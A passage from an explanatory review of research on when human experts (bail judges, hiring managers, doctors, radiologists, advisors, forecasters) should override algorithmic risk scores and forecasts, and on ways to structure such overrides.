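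Randomly assigning cases to judges is a better solution because it gives every judge the same mix of defendants. A lenient judge's records then include outcomes for the kind of people a strict judge detains.

### Recruiters who hire against the test

Employers have the same gap in their records, since they never learn how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li worked around it in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) by comparing managers with one another. They studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms had introduced an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could follow the grades or ignore them. The data from after the test began cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

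The main measure of success was how long a worker stayed. Turnover was expensive because new hires spent several weeks in paid training and the median stay was only 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%, so the grades contained useful information.

A manager makes an exception when she hires a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. Suppose ten greens and ten yellows apply for five jobs, and she hires four greens and one yellow. She has hired that yellow over six greens, which counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have produced the maximum of 50 exceptions, so her exception rate is 6/50, or 12%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

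Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter, or about six days for a worker who would otherwise have stayed 99. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

Managers may not have had equally good applicants, though, because the firms didn't assign applicants at random. A manager might hire yellows because that month's greens were weak or had turned down offers, and the data don't record declined offers. Averaging each manager's exceptions over many months reduces this problem. The result also held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires.

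They could also check some exceptions more directly, because managers sometimes passed over an applicant whom the firm hired in a later month. Greens hired this way stayed about 4% longer than the yellows whom managers had chosen ahead of them, but the estimate is imprecise. The evidence against hiring reds is stronger. When managers had chosen a red first, the greens they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the yellows about 12% longer.

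The study compares managers who make many exceptions with managers who make fewer, so a manager's best one or two exceptions could still be worthwhile. The managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more when hiring for skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork.

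### Bail judges against a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. Defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, depending on who was working that shift. Judges received a report with an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain, along with facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. They generally decided from this report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

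The judges reversed 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers will reverse many recommendations even if she agrees with its ranking of defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. The measure is

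ΔM = misconduct rate of the people she released − misconduct rate of the people the algorithm would have released.

If ΔM is positive, her overrides did harm. If she only wanted a different release rate, it is zero.

The second rate is the one that selective labels hide. To estimate it for everyone below a given risk score, the researchers looked at how the defendants' misconduct rate in that group varied with the share each judge released. They fitted a line and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone in the group. Some judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line didn't have to extend far. Without random assignment, the data would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of the judges were worse than the algorithm, depending on assumptions about the detained defendants.

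Angelova and colleagues use it to estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, although the standard error is 14 percentage points.

The overall rates show how judges could do worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those released. The 9% is very rough, since a one-point error in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of misbehavior but increased the total number of incidents.

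The algorithm was a simple points system, so it wasn't hard to improve on. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges seem to have made better decisions than the algorithm. That share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or as high as 20%. The data are also too noisy to reliably identify which judges these are.

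Differences in skill between judges persisted over time. Angelova and colleagues split the cases of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half. For each percentage point worse that a judge's early record predicted she would do relative to the algorithm, her later results were 0.69 points worse on average. If the early differences had been luck, this figure would have been near zero. Persistence alone doesn't prove that the best judges beat the algorithm, because the same pattern would appear if all the judges did worse than it by different amounts.

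To find out what good judges do differently, the researchers sorted judges into high-skill and low-skill groups. They set a generous standard, counting a judge as high-skill if she had more than a 10% chance of matching or beating the algorithm. The misconduct rate averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's in the high-skill group and 3.5 points above it in the low-skill group.

High-skill judges overrode about as often as other judges. Among recruiters, by contrast, those who made more exceptions tended to make worse hires. Judges' experience, sex, race, politics, law degrees and prior work as prosecutors were not clearly related to their skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but testing eight characteristics gives about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

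The two groups of judges treated the facts in the algorithm much alike but differed more over facts it left out. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong sign of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge predicted misconduct better. An out-of-state address is as easy to confirm as a broken leg, but it lacks the near-certain link to the outcome that Meehl required.

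After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges also released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed.

In a survey, low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while high-skill judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. In their actual decisions, high-skill judges were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to demand money. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from helping the people they released rather than from choosing better whom to release.

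### A trial that favored the judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a result less favorable to algorithms, from a trial that randomized whether a judge saw a risk score's recommendation. Seeing it didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail any more accurate. But replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made those decisions less accurate.

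Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a 2025 account of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues and describe the trial as the first field experiment of its kind. It covered 1,891 cases, and judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70% of the time. The score had a higher rate of false positives than the judges, so relying on it alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail for more people.

This result may not conflict with the one from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the judge or the algorithm was better at ranking defendants by risk. The trial compared actual decisions with the score's recommendations. If a score ranks defendants well but recommends cash bail too readily, a judge can improve on its recommendations just by being more lenient, without spotting any exceptions.

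In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that recommendations based on the scores influenced judges less over time.

### Overrides that change the outcome

Staff who supervise offenders can also override risk scores, usually by moving a person into a higher or lower risk category. Guay and Parent (2018) studied this practice with the LS/CMI, a widely used inventory, in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*. Parent et al. (2022) examine a version for young offenders in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*. They cite Guay and Parent, and Chappell and colleagues, as showing that overrides make the tool less predictive of reoffending.

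One possible reason is double counting. An abstract of the youth study from CIRICS, a research group in Quebec, links upward overrides to criminal history, peer relations, personality and attitudes, all of which the inventory already scores. A caseworker who moves a teenager up a category because of his friends may therefore be counting that factor twice.

But an override can look like a bad prediction because it worked. If an officer puts a parolee under closer supervision and this keeps him out of trouble, the records will show a "high-risk" person who didn't reoffend.

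Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found a similar pattern in Georgia, where a parolee's risk score determines which of three levels of supervision the system recommends. They examined 8,352 cases near the cutoffs between levels. The table shows how many parolees were rearrested within three years.

| Parole officer's choice | Cases | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
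| Followed the score | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| More lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

Assamidanov and Powell conclude that stricter supervision prevented arrests, while lenient overrides had no significant effect. This would explain why the parolees whom officers treated as riskier had fewer arrests, a result that makes the stricter overrides look wrong if judged as predictions. The conclusion relies on what they describe as the random assignment of officers to parolees. Even with random assignment, officers who favor strict supervision may differ in other ways, such as how much they help parolees find work.

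Even if the extra supervision worked, the officers didn't necessarily choose the right people for it. It might have prevented just as many arrests among parolees whose recommended level they left unchanged. The officers showed skill at spotting exceptions only if the parolees they chose benefited more from extra supervision than others with similar scores would have.

### Fairness, severity and mercy

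The Georgia officers may also have cared more about some crimes than others. Parolees who got stricter supervision had fewer earlier arrests for drugs but more for violence, an average of 1.32 compared with 0.92 for those whose officers followed the score. The study counts any new arrest, whether for a felony or a misdemeanor, so an officer concerned mainly with violence could seem to choose badly even if his choices served that concern.

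Recruiters might likewise accept shorter stays in return for better work. Hoffman and colleagues tested this with data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, and the estimates rule out all but a very small gain. Since the employees worked alone on a single task, managers had few other benefits to pursue.

In the bail study, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but Angelova and colleagues checked whether some judges had other priorities. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so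 the low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

Such tests can detect only aims that show up in the data, and mercy towards a parent may not show up there. Rambachan (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, made weaker assumptions about what judges want. He still estimated that at least 20% of the judges in another set of bail data made systematic prediction errors. But whether replacing all the judges' decisions with an algorithm's would be better depended on how one weighed the competing goals.

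Judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk when sentencing, so departing from the risk score isn't necessarily a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' lenient departures in Virginia were related to defendants' age, marital status and employment. Some of these departures may have been deliberate mercy. But black defendants also tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which none of those aims justifies. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following the tool's recommendations to keep low-risk offenders out of prison would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Whether judges should have followed those recommendations depends partly on how much extra crime one would accept to keep people out of prison.

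Some overrides may depend less on what a judge knows about the defendant than on who will be blamed for the outcome. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. She suggests that recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the algorithm had also recommended release.

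### Doctors who have seen the patient

Medicine has some of the better evidence in favor of human judgment. Dawes and colleagues mention a study by Brannen and colleagues in which a critical care doctor made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so may have noticed things the score left out. But the next version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave the hospital.

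These studies compare doctors' own predictions with a formula's, so they don't directly test overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who studied doctors' departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most of the departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

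By contrast, Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. One explanation is that they know when a guideline doesn't apply. But this doesn't show that their choices were right, since doctors may be as overconfident about their own treatment as about anyone else's.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists benefit from seeing an algorithm's predictions. On average, the predictions didn't make radiologists more likely to decide correctly unless the radiologists also received contextual information.

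## Do experts know things that the model does not?

Some experts clearly do, even in fields where their overrides make predictions worse. Emergency doctors, college advisors and radiologists all show signs of having information that the model lacks. A poor record of overrides doesn't rule this out, because people can misuse good information, as the first section showed.

### Poor predictions can contain good information

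*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that an expert can have useful information even when no rescaling would make her predictions as accurate as an algorithm's. In the paper's example, an outcome depends on two factors, one available to both the algorithm and the expert, and the other only to the expert. The algorithm estimates the effect of the shared factor precisely, while the expert registers only whether each factor is favorable or unfavorable.

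Suppose the season moves a product's sales 10 units above or below average, and a large customer's plans independently move them another 2 units up or down. A formula that uses only the season is always wrong by 2 units, so its mean squared error is 4. A planner knows both facts but uses a crude rule, adding 1 for each favorable factor and subtracting 1 for each unfavorable one. When both are favorable, she predicts sales 2 units above average, but they are 12 above. Her mean squared error is 82. Multiplying all her predictions by six, the factor that minimizes the error, only reduces it to 32.

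Yet anyone with both predictions could work out sales exactly. In a good season she predicts 2 if the customer's plans are favorable and 0 if they aren't, so the company can infer those plans, the only information the formula lacks, from her prediction. A company that looked only at error rates would ignore her and lose that information.

### Swapping judgments between matched cases

Alur and colleagues devised a test that looks for private information without comparing accuracy. It checks whether an expert's judgments are still related to outcomes among cases that look the same to the model:

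1. Pair up cases that have identical, or nearly identical, values on all the model's inputs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two judgments and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the expert's errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and find the share of shuffled data sets with fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random.

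If the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the model's inputs, her judgments of two matched cases are interchangeable, so the real assignment should do no better than a shuffled one. A very small share in step 4 is therefore evidence that she knows something relevant that the model's inputs leave out.

Suppose a doctor has seen 20 pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have the same risk score. In 14 pairs, she made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome, so swapping her decisions wouldn't change her number of errors. In the other six, she admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed the hospital. She admitted the right patient in five of these pairs and the wrong one in the sixth.

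Without private information, she would have been as likely to choose the wrong patient as the right one in each of the six pairs, which makes all 64 possible patterns of right and wrong choices equally likely. She got five right. Six patterns match that record, and one, with all six right, beats it. Counting each tie as half, the probability of doing this well by chance is 4 in 64, or about 6%. This is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold. Needless admissions in the other 14 pairs would lower her accuracy without affecting this result.

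Exact matches become rare when a model has many inputs. With near matches, the doctor may treat two patients differently because of a small difference that the model can also see. Let L be the number of pairs and K the number of shuffles. Let ε be the largest amount by which the chance of the real assignment, in any pair, differs from one half when the expert has no private information. If researchers set their threshold at α, the chance of a false alarm is at most

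α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1).

With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, imperfect matching could raise the false alarm rate by up to 9.5 percentage points. Including more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the extra pairs are usually worse matches.

### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score is a number from 0 to 23 calculated from nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

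The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome, which meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and then returning as an inpatient within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
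|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than any of these rules. They were evidently trying not to send home anyone in danger, and the most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had bad outcomes.

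The swap test nevertheless found strong evidence of private information. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, the two patients differed in both the doctors' decision and the outcome. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs. None of the 1,000 shuffled data sets had fewer errors than the real one.

The evidence that the doctors have extra information is strong, but the measured benefit is small. Random swapping would produce an average of 44 errors in those 44 pairs, and the doctors made 4. Avoiding 40 errors among 2,000 patients adds 2 percentage points to accuracy, while the best rule in the table beats the doctors by 24. Their information could be more valuable than the 2 points suggest, because some of those errors would have been dangerous and because doctors who admit nearly everyone have few chances to show what they know.

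No model trained on the nine facts alone could capture this information, but a model with more inputs might. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't part of the score. If the doctors were noticing which patients took blood thinners, the hospital could ask every patient about them and add the answer to the formula. A positive result shows that the model is missing something, which may be a reason to extend the model rather than let doctors overrule it.

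The test also assumes that a judgment doesn't affect the outcome. Here it might, because a patient in the hospital can get an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome, while a similar patient at home recovers without one. A specialist usually decides on the procedure instead of the emergency doctor, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Experts can also add something without extra facts. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), radiologists had only the same chest X-rays as eight leading algorithms. They did not consistently beat the algorithms on average, but they did better than all eight on a subset containing 29.6% of the cases. Their advantage on those cases must have come from reading the images differently.

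### Advisors who change the outcome

College advisors try to improve a student's results as well as predict them, which makes their knowledge harder to test. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the swap test to data from a randomized trial at Georgia State University. In the trial, 520 students received intensive advising, supported by software that flagged at-risk students, and 517 received ordinary advising. After four years, the treated students' grade averages were 0.16 points higher.

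Five advisors held 5,269 meetings with the treated students. After each meeting, they recorded which of 20 listed interventions they had used, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counseling. The trial results suggest that the program worked, but they don't show how much the advisors' judgment contributed.

Schechtman and colleagues call an advisor's intervention expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of a fact about the student that the algorithm couldn't see, and that fact makes the intervention more helpful. For example, one student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, so the advisor drew up a schedule with classrooms close together. The same schedule would have helped less if the student could walk easily.

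Data on students, interventions and outcomes can't prove that advisors target their help expertly, however large the sample. Suppose that, among students with identical records, those who planned their degrees with an advisor get better grades. The planning may have raised their grades, or advisors may have done more planning with students who were already keen, and it made no difference. Schechtman and colleagues prove that a world with expertly targeted actions and a world without them can generate exactly the same data.

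The swap test can still check a necessary condition. If an advisor's actions are expertly targeted, they should be related to outcomes among matched students, unless two effects cancel exactly. Advisors often step in when a student is in trouble, which can make the relationship negative, so the researchers tested both directions. They excluded students with missing data, leaving 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

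Five types of intervention passed. Developing a degree plan was associated with high grades that semester, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next semester. Asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about progress towards a degree were all associated with lower grades. These five types accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data, so the researchers estimate that two thirds of interventions were plausibly targeted using expertise.

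That estimate favors the advisors. It counts every use of an intervention that passed, although advisors recommended schedules to most students by default, and students who ask about next semester's classes probably already plan to return. The researchers also lacked the software's past risk scores, so they matched students on the semester and on facts from enrollment, such as high school grades and test scores. An advisor who reacted to a course the student failed last semester could therefore seem to have private information, even though a computer could easily use the same grade.

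The advisors' written comments are better evidence. They mention a student with no permanent home, another who was attending college under pressure from their father, and a third who had been dropped from courses for not paying and had no books. A risk model is unlikely to have most of these facts. But the researchers found 166 reasons for asking a student to make an appointment, and 109 of them concerned low engagement. Typically the student had missed an appointment or failed to book one, which is information an online calendar could supply.

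### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether people can tell that a model's output is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers on a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect, who decide which calls the county should investigate. Starting in August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. They needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated.

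Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores and compared both sets of scores with the workers' decisions.

Workers noticed serious cases even when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher correct score for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Calls that should have carried the "mandatory" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared.

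The workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They chose to investigate 66% of all calls labeled mandatory and 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest range of scores, the researchers found no comparably clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. So the hotline workers seem to have picked out families with greater needs.

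These results don't show that anyone realized the score was faulty. The workers had heard the call and could look up the county's records, so they may have formed their own view of the family and given the score limited weight. Most of the errors were also small. The correct information was often in the records, so a worker who found it was recovering something the model should have had rather than adding private information. Checking the records helps protect against data faults, but the results are weak evidence that workers can spot the mistakes of a model that is running properly.

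De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. New staff who have always had a score might be worse at checking it. The tool also didn't show its inputs or explain its scores. Seeing the inputs might have alerted workers to the false zeros, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to look at the records.

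### Having the information and using it

People combine private information badly with a model's prediction, even when that information is known to be valuable. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had seen only the X-ray, while the history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

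The researchers scored each reading against the average opinion of five chest specialists. Access to patients' histories brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to that average. Some of this gain may have come from the specialists having read the same histories, but it is a direct sign that the radiologists had relevant information the AI lacked.

The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance on average, although they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They also didn't help significantly more when radiologists had the patient's history, so these results don't fit the last section's description of the 2023 version. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their estimates about 18% of the way towards the AI's. With the predictions, they did better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worse when it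 was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though the predictions and their own readings were based on the same image.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, until she sees a shadow on the X-ray that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI also reports 80% because of the same shadow. If she treats the AI's estimate as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she reaches 16 to 1, or 94%, although she has learned nothing new. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the related theoretical point that the effect of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

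People also fail to tell when they know something the algorithm doesn't. They average its prediction with their own, using the same weight each time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A planner knows about a promotion for one of them and correctly expects 200. She has no news about the other but guesses 140, and it sells 100. If she gives her forecasts and the algorithm's equal weight, she enters 150 and 120, which are wrong by 50 and 20. Any constant weight would leave an error on at least one product, because she needed to rely entirely on her own forecast for the first and entirely on the algorithm's for the second.

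Balakrishnan and colleagues found this tendency in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products, and it increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it combined them. This makes sense because a planner can't tell whether news of a promotion is private information unless she knows whether the algorithm already includes promotions.

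Participants in a third experiment were encouraged not to average, but to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information. This reduced error by 34%. They were online participants doing an artificial task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to experienced planners. But the mistake of averaging would explain much of the record in demand forecasting.

### Weather forecasters and improving models

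Weather forecasters have revised computer predictions for decades, so their scores show how an expert's contribution changes as the model improves. Since the 1970s, the US National Weather Service has used statistical formulas to correct the output of its physics-based models for local conditions. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics* (Baars and Mass, 2005) compared forecasters with these formulas on temperature and the chance of rain. A simple average of the formulas' predictions did about as well as the forecasters or better. Forecasters did best relative to the formulas on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal.

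Weather forecasters added more to forecasts of heavy rain. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) examined next-day forecasts of at least an inch of rain over about two decades. Forecasters improved on two American models by 20–40% and on the more accurate European model by 5–15%. They also improved on one set of statistical guidance for temperatures several days ahead, and the gains were generally large when they changed it by 8°F or more. The gains from these large changes resemble the success of demand planners' large adjustments.

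However, the forecasters did not beat the best guidance available at about the same time, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. Better statistical processing could therefore also add much of what the forecasters added to a single model. Some of their advantage on the first day probably came from radar and satellite images that arrived after the model had started its run. The model lacks such information only until its next run includes it.

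AI models have since improved weather forecasts further. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally alongside its physics-based model, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. Both studies of human forecasters are older than these systems, so their percentages can't be used to estimate what a forecaster adds in 2026. Measuring that requires scoring forecasters' changes against the AI guidance they now receive, separately for each variable and lead time.

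## What works better than letting people override freely?

It often works better to ask people for less than a whole new forecast. Forecasters in experiments became more accurate when they had to give a reason for each change, or when they reported only what they knew that the model didn't. Averaging a manager's forecast with the model's also tends to be more accurate than either one. Limits on the size of adjustments have a mixed record, because people work around some limits, while other limits block the adjustments most worth making. When the same kind of exception recurs, it is usually best to add it to the model.

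### Asking for a reason

Goodwin (2000) tested three small changes to the way people adjust forecasts. In one version, the statistical forecast stood unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it. In another, forecasters had to record a reason for changing it. In the third, they entered an adjustment, such as +50, instead of a new forecast, such as 650. Special events sometimes disturbed the sales patterns, so only some periods needed an adjustment. The explicit request and the recorded reason both made forecasts more accurate. Entering an adjustment was less successful.

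Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) report in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* that recording a reason reduced unnecessary adjustments without deterring useful ones. Even having to answer the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" made people less likely to adjust unnecessarily.

The requirement to give a reason deterred unwarranted adjustments, probably because a planner with news of a promotion can write it down in a few seconds, while one who merely dislikes the shape of the graph has to invent a reason. But people easily invent explanations for random swings, and a planner whose boss wants a higher forecast can always find a reason for one.

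A reason for an override is more useful if someone else can check it, much as an X-ray can confirm the broken leg in Meehl's example. A colleague can verify that "the customer has cancelled order 4417" but not that "the market feels strong".

### Banning small adjustments

Small adjustments waste time and seldom help much, so a company might set a minimum size for adjustments. Goodwin and colleagues tested this with 130 students in Sydney, who each forecast 41 months of sales for one product. A supermarket promotion affected nine months. In seven others, the students saw rumors or managers' hunches, such as a sales manager's gut feeling that sales would be slightly better than expected.

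One group could adjust the baseline forecasts freely. A second group got an error message if they tried to make an adjustment smaller than a minimum, which was 31 units for products with steady sales and 51 for products with erratic sales. They could then enter a larger adjustment or accept the baseline. If people in a third group tried to adjust in a month without a promotion, they saw a warning that this would probably reduce accuracy. If they left a promotion month unadjusted, they saw a message advising them to consider adjusting it.

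The table shows the MAPE, measured against the underlying level of sales before the researchers added random noise.

| Type of month | Baseline | Free adjustment | Small adjustments banned | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumor | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| All months | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

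Banning small adjustments made forecasts significantly less accurate than allowing free adjustment. Students made fewer adjustments in ordinary months, but when the software blocked a small one, they often entered a larger one. They did this after 35% of blocked adjustments in ordinary months and 67% in rumor months. In ordinary months, 93% of these enlarged adjustments failed to improve the forecast.

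The harm from a useless adjustment grows with the square of its size. Suppose a student wants to add 15 units for no good reason but enters 32 to get past the limit. If such adjustments are unrelated to the baseline's errors, they add 32² = 1,024 to the mean squared error instead of 15² = 225.

The ban also discouraged useful adjustments. Students under the ban tried to adjust in 65% of promotion months, compared with 76% for those who could adjust freely. When Fildes and colleagues simulated a ban using the four companies' records, they assumed that planners would accept the baseline, which many of the students refused to do.

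The students discovered the limit only when they hit it, and Goodwin and colleagues suggest testing a limit that people know about beforehand. That might stop some of the haggling, but it might also teach people to start with a larger number.

### Why the warnings failed

The advice was good, since in the free group more than 70% of adjustments outside promotion months failed to improve the forecast, while 83% of those in promotion months improved it. Yet students warned against adjusting a forecast still adjusted it more than three quarters of the time, even though they had to press a button to confirm. They followed the advice to adjust for a promotion about half the time.

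Goodwin and colleagues suggest that a terse warning has less influence than a colorful rumor, or that people resent having a decision challenged after they have made it. Students also rated the warnings less acceptable for use in companies than the ban (2.85 versus 3.35 out of 5). People may also resist textbook advice to adjust sparingly, such as that in OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*.

The table also implies that the students' average error would have been 20.8% if they had kept the baseline in months without a promotion and forecast the promotion months as the free group did. The baseline's error was 22.4% and the free group's was 23.4%. Software could enforce such a rule by accepting adjustments only for months with a promotion in the calendar, but it would also block adjustments for any other kind of exception.

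The participants were students with no money at stake, whose only reward was seeing their accuracy at the end. A company could enforce its limits more firmly, but its planners would also have stronger reasons to get round them.

### Letting people change a little

A cap does the opposite, allowing small adjustments and blocking large ones. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to accept an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts slightly. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a math test from nine facts about each student. They knew that the model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

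In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% chose the model over their own forecasts when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In the second study, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. In both studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors on average, because more of them used the model.

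People seem to have wanted some control, but the amount seems to have mattered little to them. The effect also appeared with human forecasts. In another experiment, letting people modify another person's forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose to use them from 21% to 41%.

A third study followed people over two rounds of forecasts. In the first round, those who had to use the model unchanged were at least as accurate as those who could adjust it, but they were less satisfied. In the second round, participants could choose their method. Average errors were 17.9 percentiles for people who made capped adjustments, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. These gaps may partly reflect who chose each method, but participants randomly offered the capped option also did better than those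 offered free adjustment.

The cap worked mostly because it led more people to use the model. If a company can require its staff to use a model, and they have no private information, these results give little reason to allow adjustments except to keep the staff satisfied.

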